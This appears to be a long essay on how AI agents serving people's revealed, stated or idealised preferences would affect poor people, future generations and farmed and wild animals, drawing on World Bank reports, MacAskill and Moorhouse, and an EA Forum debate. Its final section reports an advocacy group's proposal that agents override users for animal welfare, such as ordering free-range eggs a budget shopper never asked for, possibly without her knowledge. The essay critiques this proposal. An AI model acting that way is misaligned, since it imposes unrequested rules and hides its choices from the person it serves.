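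### Gains that need nobody's generosity

Even if richer people don't care about them, poor people could also gain from AI that makes goods and medicine cheaper, or from having AI that works for them.

How much a poor family gains from lower prices depends on what it buys. If a woman spends 60% of her income on food and AI halves the price of everything else, her cost of living falls by 20%, which is as good as a 25% raise. But she gains nothing if AI makes only software and legal advice cheaper and she has never bought either. Cheaper research could also lead companies to develop drugs for diseases of the poor, because they would need less revenue from patients to cover their costs.

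The evidence is much better for AI tutoring than for AI health care. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that AI tutoring has meaningfully improved learning in several countries. But only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure whether it improves patients' health or the quality or efficiency of their care. Hopes for cheap AI medicine therefore rest mostly on expert judgement for now, and trials that found no improvement in patients' health would count against them.

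A farmer who asks an AI on her phone about a crop disease is herself a principal, so rich people's preferences don't matter in her case. The AI still has to work out what she wants, and her purchases are a poor guide because they mostly show what she could afford. Her stated wishes therefore deserve more weight relative to her purchases than a rich person's would, although she may have learned to want little because she is poor.

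In *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the World Bank estimates that generative AI could make 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries meaningfully more productive, while 4.5% are at risk of automation. In high-income countries, the shares are 18.7% and 14.2%. Poorer countries therefore have 3.6 jobs that could benefit for every job at risk, compared with 1.3 in high-income countries. These estimates cover what AI could do to existing jobs, and they count jobs as more productive even if the workers lack electricity.

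In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable power and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet. Many more people in developing countries own a basic mobile phone than a smartphone, and developers train AI mostly on text in a few languages. The World Bank says AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if their governments quickly fix such problems. This scenario could be tested early, because the Bank thinks growth could pick up significantly before 2030.

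### Lost work and unequal gains

Most economists who have studied how AI will affect different countries expect rich ones to gain more than poor ones. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimate that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income ones. They think better access and preparation would narrow the gap but probably not close it. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) points out that poorer countries have few of the knowledge-intensive services in which AI helps most. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, which covers 56 economies, also finds that AI could widen income gaps between countries in the near future.

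Poor people can become better off even as the income gap between rich and poor countries widens. If AI raised incomes by 10% in rich countries and 4% in poor ones, the gap would grow, but fewer people would be below the poverty line, and the rich could more easily pay to help those still below it. These averages can hide losses, though. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (2026) finds that AI could favour highly skilled workers and older people with assets over young people who live on their wages.

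Imam and Temple (2026) argue in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* that a limited ability to put new knowledge to productive use holds poor countries back more than a lack of access to AI does. They estimate from past changes in productivity that a country in the lowest group would take about 65 years to leave it if its workers' education and skills were below a certain threshold, and about 25 years if they were above it. AI might break this pattern by making it easier to learn and adapt. If several countries below the threshold left the lowest group within 15 years of adopting AI, the 65-year estimate would clearly no longer apply.

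Poor countries could also lose wages and exports. According to the World Bank, generative AI is already changing jobs in South Asia, especially at firms that sell to the rest of the world, although ChatGPT has displaced far more work in rich countries. A call-centre worker who loses her job is probably not extremely poor, but she may be supporting relatives who are. The Bank also says that AI adds to the market power of ride-hailing and delivery platforms. The AI that a platform's drivers deal with may do exactly what the company wants.

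Most of these estimates concern AI that does office work. In a much worse scenario, machines also do manual work more cheaply than any human, and people who own nothing lose their wages. At the extreme, everybody in the 34 countries would need a payment equal to the poverty line. Sahoo and colleagues' figures imply that this would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, which is 1.7% of today's OECD GDP, or 0.17% if rich countries became ten times richer. Even if they did, donations at the present American rate of 0.11% could not cover the cost, but aid at 0.26% could if it all went to these payments. Poor people would then rely entirely on what others wanted for them, and whether they stayed out of extreme poverty would again depend on the difference between revealed and stated preferences. The scenario would look much less likely if wages in the poorest countries held up after robots became cheap.

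### Why future people cannot be principals

Future people cannot instruct an agent, pay for one or vote. What agents do now also affects who will exist. A legislature could appoint an AI to represent future people, but the AI would be acting on the legislature's idea of what they will want. Once born, they can have agents of their own, though only with the resources and freedoms that earlier generations leave them.

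| Standard | Preventing disasters | Saving | Use of space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed | Protects people alive now | Enough for retirement and heirs | No choices to learn from |
| Stated | Includes later lives, with a weight that depends on the question | More, if someone asks about later generations | Opinions about a choice nobody has faced |
| Idealised | Could count all lives equally | Could be far more | Anything from nature reserves to vast new populations |

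Self-interest alone justifies a lot of spending to prevent disasters that could happen soon. American regulators commonly value preventing a death at about $10 million, based partly on the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. At that value, reducing everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by one in 10,000 is worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion for the United States. That spending would also benefit future people, even if nobody cared about them. But this kind of safety is a public good, so agents that each copied one household's purchases would buy almost none of it.

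In a survey by Cropper and colleagues, the median respondent considered 45 lives in 100 years equal to one life today. At that rate, a disaster that would kill nine billion people in 2126 would count as 200 million deaths now, which is still an excellent reason to prevent it. A household's accounts would probably show no spending for that purpose. The 200 million figure is a calculation, and it would change if respondents had been discounting because they expected future cures, rather than for time itself.

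Saving could shift wealth towards people who care about the future. Suppose two families each have $1 million that earns 5% a year after inflation, and one spends 4% of its wealth each year while the other spends 1%. After a century the first family has $2.7 million and the second has about $50 million, or 95% of their combined wealth. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, warns that patient people may not have a century to build up their savings if the most important decisions come soon and are hard to reverse.

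Some of those decisions could concern space, where most physical resources are. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says advanced AI and automated manufacturing could allow expansion into space within decades. This expert judgement would be wrong if such AI arrived but industry beyond Earth still grew slowly for a generation. Idealised preferences would not settle how to use the new territory. Someone who came to believe in maximising total well-being would want to fill it with happy people, while someone who wanted the highest average might see no reason to.

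### Whether most people will aim at the best future

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how good the future will be if humanity survives. Their premise is that the best futures are a narrow target. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, which introduces the essay defending that premise, compares reaching one to an expedition looking for an island. In their model, the value of the future is the product of many factors between zero and one. A future that scores 0.9 on ten factors achieves 35% of the possible value. If one score falls to 0.01, the total drops to 0.4%.

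A society could still reach the target if most powerful people worked out what was best and wanted to bring it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that they will. People today agree on the value of health and wealth, but these help with almost any goal. Small differences in values may matter little now, but once everyone has plenty of health and wealth, someone who wants as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants people to get what they prefer may build very different worlds.

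Past moral progress is only partly reassuring, because much of it came from mistreated groups protesting and organising, which future people cannot do. Superintelligent advisers could help people think more carefully, but only if people wanted the advice and were willing to follow it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would dismiss reflection on what is best as senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see their idealised selves as undesirably alien. For example, a woman might suspect that after years of ethical reflection she would give the money for her partner's birthday present to strangers, but still want to buy the present, and an agent that serves her faithfully would presumably help her choose it.

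MacAskill and Moorhouse's broadest argument concerns whether moral truths exist independently of what people think. If such truths exist, they expect them to be strange, so people may be unwilling to act on them or even to learn them. If not, there is little reason for people with different starting points to end up with the same values. The argument is weaker if such truths exist, because it then relies on a guess about what they are like, and because people have sometimes accepted moral conclusions that once seemed strange and required sacrifices, such as that slavery should be abolished.

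The forecast that most people won't aim at the best future is an expert judgement. Researchers could begin to test it by giving people from different cultures months of help from capable AI advisers. If the participants' values converged and their spending changed, the forecast would look much weaker.

### Trade between people with different values

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care about less. In an example from *Moral trade*, Greg wants Paul to be a vegetarian and Paul wants Greg to give more to the poor, so Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Greg gives 1% of his income to an anti-poverty charity. Both think the result is better. The poor receive this money even though they have nothing to offer in the deal, and 1% is twice the share of income that ending extreme poverty would require.

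Much larger trades may be possible in future. If most people wanted a pleasant society near home and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. AI could find such deals and make contracts that nobody could break.

The gains from trade are smaller when both sides always want more. Suppose one person wants only pleasure, another wants only freedom, and each owns a galaxy. If they fill both galaxies with something almost ideal by both standards, each gets only twice as much as before, as Forethought notes. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal by a hundred standards at once. People whose values look similar may gain little too. For example, two worshippers of different gods cannot easily share a temple. Deals on goods that everyone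 values a little can produce much larger gains, but people have an incentive to let others provide those goods.

Deals over future resources may be easier to make before people are rich. A woman without decent housing might gladly trade her claim to a distant galaxy for a good house, but she may want the galaxy once she has everything she needs on Earth. An AI agent that judged a poor person's wishes only by her current purchases could therefore trade away her share of the future for far less than she would later accept.

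Trade also depends on who holds power. If a few people control everything, perhaps none of them will hold the best values. A majority could also ban what a minority values most, and threats could make the outcome worse than if nobody had bargained. MacAskill and Moorhouse's hopes for trade therefore describe a scenario in which enough power stays with people who have good values and society prevents most threats. This scenario would become less plausible if AI agents with different principals routinely failed to reach mutually beneficial deals, even with cheap and reliable contracts.

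### The estimate of 5% to 10%

MacAskill's best guess is that if humanity survives, the future will achieve 5% to 10% of its possible value on average. He had put the figure below 1% in an earlier book, and he raised it partly because of the prospect of trade. Because the estimate is an average across possible outcomes, it could reflect a 7% chance of a nearly perfect future and a 93% chance of one worth almost nothing.

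The estimate leaves out s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vast scale. The blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes this its main criticism of the underlying model, which cannot produce a future worse than nothing. If 7 of the 93 percentage points for worthless futures belonged instead to futures as bad as the best one is good, the average would fall to about zero. Moorhouse replied to a similar question that he and MacAskill had set such futures aside to keep their argument focused, not because they thought them very unlikely or unworthy of attention.

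The blog post also objects that nobody knows what the world will be like after very advanced AI, and that moral trade matters only if some people have the right values, most don't, and those who do have significant power. The last point is less damaging on some moral views, where MacAskill and Moorhouse think a small minority might be enough. For example, if there is a limit to how good a future can be, people who want to reach it may need only a small share of all resources. But if value keeps growing with each additional galaxy, a minority with one galaxy in a thousand may achieve very little of what was possible. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which view is right.

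Moorhouse points out that a future with only a tiny fraction of the best possible value might still have none of today's suffering and more joy and freedom than all of history so far. This is a good reason not to treat the missing 90% as a loss that people would feel. It also supports one reader's suggestion that humanity should work on steady improvements, since MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think it will probably miss the best future whatever it aims at.

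Nobody can measure the value of the best possible future, so no single observation could show the 5% to 10% estimate to be wrong. Evidence can still strengthen or weaken the judgements behind it. The estimate should rise if very rich people start to give away most of their income, or if people with AI advisers come to agree on moral questions. It should fall if AI agents begin to make and carry out threats for their principals.

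## Forecasts for animals

Unlike future people, animals will never be able to instruct AI agents of their own. A principal-faithful AI will therefore help animals only if its principals want it to, or if something its principals want for other reasons also helps animals.

### The debate of March 2026

From 23 to 29 March 2026, members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, voted on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks. EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) shows the final vote as a picture of voters' positions on a scale, without a count. Steven Rouk, a participant, saw a slight majority disagreeing. Voters clustered around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", with a large gap around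 "mostly agree".

The debate produced 18 dedicated posts, according to the organiser's selection, *Best of*. Their writers included staff at animal organisations, such as Simon Eckerström Liedholm at Wild Animal Initiative and Hannah McKay at Rethink Priorities, as well as Jim Buhler and Michael Dickens.

The vote is weak evidence, partly because people were answering different questions. *AGI & Animals* (Tremlett, 2026), the thread that opened the discussion, let voters decide what "AGI" and "goes well" meant. *Announcing* (2026) had added the word "probably" and defined it as 70%. Dickens put the chance of a good outcome for animals at about 70%, so he concluded that he should vote in the exact middle. Buhler voted 0% because he thought nobody had grounds for an opinion either way, but people who were sure of disaster would give the same answer. For the first few hours, the scale also had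 no labels showing which end meant agreement.

The voters were also far from typical. In an earlier vote on the same forum, 564 users leaned clearly towards spending an extra $100 million on animal welfare rather than global health. The voters' opinions can't show what the public wants for animals, and none of them has a track record of forecasting anything like this.

The individual estimates are more useful because they come with reasons. Two of the estimates in the table come from *AI probably won’t make factory farms obsolete*, a forum post that replies to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. Both concern only cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells without slaughtering an animal.

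| Who | Estimate | What it is the chance of |
|---|---|---|
| Tristan Katz | 20% | AGI going well for animals, most of which are wild |
| Eckerström Liedholm | About 30% | AGI going well for animals, with a focus on wild ones |
| Aidan Kankyoku | 70% | AGI going well for animals |
| Dickens | About 70% | AGI going well for animals |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 80% × 70% = 56% | Cultivated meat arriving and displacing factory farms |
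| *AI probably won’t make factory farms obsolete* | 80% × 40% = 32% | Cultivated meat, or another method without living animals, supplying most meat |

### Reasons for pessimism, optimism and neither

Eckerström Liedholm started from 50% and moved down. He thinks that if AGI goes well for humans, its developers will most likely have aligned it with something close to the values of an average person today, and those values permit factory farming. If AI then fixed those values in place, people's moral concern could not widen later. He also expects AGI within roughly 5 to 25 years, which leaves little time to change people's values first.

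His definitions account for some of the pessimism. He counts AGI as going well for humans if they end up at least as well off as they are now, but as going well for animals only if their good experiences come to outweigh their bad ones and the ratio is clearly better than today's. An AGI that changed nothing would therefore count as going well for humans but not for animals. Someone who asked only whether animals would be somewhat better off could accept all his reasoning and still give a higher estimate.

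Buhler distrusts every number in the table. Many considerations point each way, any forecast probably leaves some out, and he sees little reason to think that people weigh them better than chance. This objection is stronger against forecasts about wild animals on other planets than against forecasts about meat, where sales, prices and laws provide some feedback. He also points out that an AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably end animal farming as a side effect, so ending it would not count as an advantage of safe AI. That matters for whether AI safety work helps animals, but the choice between stated and revealed preferences arises only if people survive.

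Many sceptics in the thread pointed out that the technology that made people richer also created factory farms. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* notes that in the 1930s, keeping chickens indoors looked unworkable because the birds lacked sunlight and disease spread quickly. Synthetic vitamin D and antibiotics solved both problems. Erich Grunewald replied that people's values have still improved, as the treatment of pets and working animals suggests, and that technology will eventually favour animals. He expects meat substitutes to have more room to improve than meat, because meat is already cheap, tasty and convenient.

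Optimists also argue that a small share of great wealth would be enough. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal everything the world produces today, or more than $1,500 for each of the 70 billion land animals that farms kill in a year. That would be enough to keep chickens very comfortably. But 1% of household spending is at least 160 times what Americans now give to farmed animals. If people kept giving the same share, a hundredfold rise in income would still provide a hundred times as much money for animals, though people could also afford much more meat.

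### What shoppers would do

An agent that follows the preferences shown by a shopper's purchases will keep buying factory-farmed meat until a substitute is a better deal for her. Suppose a substitute costs $1 less than a chicken breast, and she would pay 60 cents to keep the taste and familiarity of real chicken and 10 cents to spare the chicken. She gains $1.10 from switching and loses 60 cents, so the agent switches.

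Now suppose her income rises a hundredfold, prices stay the same, and she becomes willing to pay a hundred times as much for everything she cares about. Switching still saves her $1, and sparing a chicken is now worth $10 to her, but she gives up taste and familiarity worth $60 to her, so she goes back to chicken. A low price can get today's shoppers to switch, but very rich ones will switch only if they like the substitute at least as much, after counting whatever they feel for the animal.

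*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* reaches the same conclusion using the example of a millionaire who can buy a year's supply of ordinary meat for $10 or cultivated meat for $10.25, and picks the one he prefers. The post adds that AI would also make animal farming cheaper, through automation and better breeding. Feed would then be the main cost of both products. Cultivated meat saves the energy an animal uses to grow bones or walk around, but shrimp waste little energy, needing less than two kilograms of feed per kilogram of growth. Substitutes might therefore become cheaper than beef long before they become cheaper than shrimp. Replacing beef first would spare fewer animals than replacing shrimp first, since one cow provides as much meat as thousands of shrimp.

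Greater wealth could do more to improve how farms treat animals. By Woolley's estimates, the median Californian shopper would pay only about a tenth of what a cage-free label adds to the price of eggs. If her willingness to pay rose in line with her income, she would buy cage-free eggs once she was about ten times richer. The post makes a similar argument about animal welfare in general, but notes that farms already neglect improvements that would cost almost nothing.

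### Cultivated meat so far

Producers grow cultivated meat in steel tanks called bioreactors, where cells multiply in a nutrient liquid. *AI and Cultivated Meat* (Moulange and McAuliffe, 2026), a report for Rethink Priorities, found a consensus among industry experts that cultivated meat can't sustain a higher price than ordinary meat. A widely cited 2021 analysis estimated a production cost of $37 per kilogram at large scale, far more than shops charge for chicken. The nutrient liquid has since become much cheaper. One study funded by a producer put it at $0.63 a litre, and another company claims $0.07. However, companies have an incentive to give low figures, and a cheaper liquid saves little if each kilogram of meat needs more of it.

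Factories are a larger obstacle. Moulange and McAuliffe cite an estimate that producing just 0.3% of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the bioreactor capacity of the pharmaceutical industry. Believer Meats built a plant that could make 12,000 tonnes a year, then filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 after allegedly leaving $34 million in construction bills unpaid. Investment in cultivated meat fell from about $1 billion in 2021 to $74 million in 2025. But one company has tested a £12,500 version of a bioreactor that can cost £250,000.

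Companies find steaks and chicken breasts harder to copy than mince because the cells have to grow into the layered structure of muscle. The idea of cultivated meat may put people off less than its makers fear. In one experiment, people ate two ordinary burgers, one of which they believed was cultivated, and rated that one tastier. However, the researchers had served it in smaller pieces, which may have made it seem special.

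Moulange and McAuliffe expect AI to help most with the science of cultivated meat over the next five years or so, including the nutrient liquid, the move to larger tanks and perhaps taste. But there is too little public data to train the tools, and they found no published case of a cultivated-meat company using AI to improve taste. Non-profits are collecting taste data for plant-based products, where the same methods could work sooner. AI might also shorten a two-and-a-half-year approval process by 6 to 12 months, on assumptions the researchers call optimistic. They found no obvious way for AI to overcome hostility from politicians or consumers.

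McKay's post argued that even AGI would not automatically replace farmed meat. She illustrated this with made-up odds: a 95% chance that AGI solves the science, 85% that factories can scale up affordably, 50% that regulators speed up, 40% that political opposition eases and 70% that consumers accept the product. If these are independent, the chance that all five happen is about 11%. They are probably not independent, because politicians might drop their opposition to a product that voters had come to like. If opposition always eased once the other four conditions were met, the chance would be 28%.

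### Votes, stated concern and reflection

Voters can restrict factory farming before shoppers stop buying its products, as Californians did with cages. Suppose an average American family, which spends about $1,600 a year on meat, fish and eggs, would pay $100 a year for all the country's farm animals to live better. It would vote for a law that raised its bill by 6% but not for one that raised it by 10%. Technology that makes good treatment or good substitutes cheaper also lowers the cost of such laws, so a strict law could pass while most people were still buying ordinary meat.

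But politics can also protect factory farming. By April 2026, eight US states had banned the sale of cultivated meat, some of them temporarily, and about 21.5% of Americans lived in a state that banned selling or producing it. Italy and Hungary had also banned it. In the European Union, four countries with more than 35% of the population between them can block a new food. Italy, France and Austria, which have about 30%, issued a joint statement of concern about cultivated meat in 2024, so one more country of moderate size would give them enough votes to block it. By contrast, *TAI-driven clean meat won’t solve the problem but changes movement strategy anyway* notes that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy approved cultivated meat in May 2025, subject to conditions, which could matter to as many as two billion people.

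Legislatures passed these bans on cultivated meat, and Moulange and McAuliffe think the bans reflect farmers' economic interests as well as cultural politics. An AI that treated every law as a record of what citizens want would conclude that Floridians object to cultivated meat, even though many of them have never had an opinion about it.

Following stated preferences might end factory farming, since many people say they would ban it. An agent that acted on those statements would stop buying factory-farmed products. But other stated preferences would keep factory farming going. Among Americans who were unlikely to try cultivated meat, 37% said they preferred conventional meat, 36% didn't think cultivated meat was natural and 26% wanted to help farmers. Hypothetical answers also overstate how readily people give up meat. In a study that Moulange and McAuliffe cite, 59% of the meals people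 chose in a hypothetical exercise contained no meat, compared with 36% of actual sales.

An agent could get a more reliable answer by giving its principal a blind tasting of slaughtered chicken and a substitute, then asking which she wants it to buy. If she can't tell them apart and still asks for the slaughtered chicken, she has a real preference for it. If she doesn't mind which it buys, her years of buying chicken were not evidence of whether she wanted an animal to die.

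Forecasts of what people would want on reflection are the most disputed. One commenter in Tremlett's thread could hardly imagine a reflective process that didn't conclude that animals matter. But Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* observes that many highly intelligent people who believe deeply in fairness and compassion give animals almost no weight. Other people are attached to the idea of natural food from contented animals, and might remain so even if a superintelligent adviser told them that cultivated meat was identical. After careful thought, they could well reject battery cages but keep eating pasture-raised meat. Factory farming would then end while other animal farming continued, an outcome that may be easier to achieve than universal agreement that killing animals is wrong.

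### Wild animals

Most animals are wild, and few people have settled preferences about how those animals' lives should go. A household that buys both birdseed and rat poison reveals what kind of garden it likes, but not whether it thinks a sparrow's life is worth living. Eckerström Liedholm cites surveys in which people showed some support for helping wild animals in narrow ways, and less concern for rats and flies. He doubts that this support extends to changing nature on a large scale. He is unsure whether wild animals' good experiences outweigh their bad ones, but thinks it somewhat more likely that they don't.

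So far, people have affected wild animals much more through their use of land than through any wish to help or harm them. Farmers cleared forests to grow food, and the animals living there disappeared as a side effect. A faithful AI could change wild populations in the same unplanned way. Suppose cheap substitutes for beef put cattle ranches out of business and the pasture returns to forest. There would be fewer cattle and many more mice, birds and insects. If those animals' lives are mostly good, the benefit would be greater than the ranchers' former customers intended. If most die young and in pain, the new suffering could exceed what the cattle were spared. New mines, cities and data centres would instead reduce wild populations. No principal would have chosen either result for the animals' sake, so neither would be evidence of what people wanted for them.

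The stakes are higher if people spread life to other planets. Eckerström Liedholm notes that the number of animals on Earth can't fall below zero, while the number of planets that people could seed with life is very large. Suppose there is a 1% chance that people create ecosystems on 1,000 planets, each with as many wild animals as Earth. The expected increase is then ten times Earth's wild animal population. For someone who thinks wild lives are mostly bad, this small chance could outweigh the certain removal of all wild suffering on Earth, while someone who thinks they are mostly good would consider it the best part of the forecast.

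Several people in the thread doubted that humans would bring animals to space colonies. Animals are an inefficient way to feed a colony, and an advanced society might not need wild ecosystems to keep its air and water clean. The outcome could depend on taste, since people who love forests may want them on Mars. If an agent asked its principal whether she would like a forest there, she would probably talk about the trees and not the animals that would live among them.

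### Giving AI its own concern for animals

If people's preferences are unlikely to protect animals, developers could train AI to care about animals directly. Anima International, an animal advocacy group, set up a team to work on this in 2026, led by Kankyoku. It wants to supply good training data, publish tests that compare how models treat animals, and influence regulation. It says it led a successful campaign in 2025 to include animal welfare in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It prefers Anthropic's approach, which lists animal welfare among the things Claude should weigh, to OpenAI's, which discourages moralising.

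How much this would matter depends on how much AI decides. If AI remains a tool that people can customise, its own values will have little effect. If it advises people, its values might have a moderate effect. If it makes the important decisions, they could permanently determine what happens to animals. Anima fears that current models may shape the values of later ones.

In Anima's more specific examples, an AI would act against its principals' wishes well before it took over anything. Anima says a company's purchasing agent should choose higher-welfare meat and eggs even at a reasonably higher cost, and models should hold to animal welfare even when it conflicts with satisfying the user. If a woman on a tight budget asks her agent for the cheapest eggs and it orders free-range ones, the agent is no longer principal-faithful, and she may never find out.

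Anima responds that animals are always third parties, and an AI that defers to every user will never protect them. Developers already stop their models from helping users harm other people. But most of those limits match laws and widely shared morals, whereas ordinary eggs are legal and most households buy them. A developer who made its models refuse to help users buy them would impose a rule that no legislature had passed. The refusals might not help many hens either. Anima estimates that freely available models match the best commercial ones after about eight months, so a customer could soon switch to one that complied.

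How much concern to give animals is also an open question. Anima cites an estimate that a human's capacity for pleasure and suffering is between 1 and about 100,000 times a chicken's. Across that range, 70 billion chickens would count as much as anywhere from 700,000 to 70 billion people. Eckerström Liedholm warns that even smaller creatures could outweigh humanity. If the sea held 10²⁰ tiny crustaceans and each counted for a billionth of a human, together they would count more than twelve times as much as all eight billion people. An AI that took this sum literally might treat human extinction as a minor loss. He therefore favours open-ended guidance over fixed rules or a built-in duty to maximise animal welfare, and would rather see advocates work with AI companies than flood the training data.

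A more modest option is an AI that mentions animals when they are relevant and favours them only when its principal has no preference. If two cartons of eggs cost the same and taste the same to her, it picks the one from the farm that treats its hens better. This doesn't override her preferences as long as she knows about the default and can switch it off. It would achieve little today, because better treatment usually costs more. In a much richer world, where the price difference might be too small for her to care about, it could decide many purchases. It wouldn't help a chicken if the buyer insists on conventionally farmed products. It also wouldn't settle what an AI should do for wild animals, because most principals have no preference about them and animal ethicists disagree.
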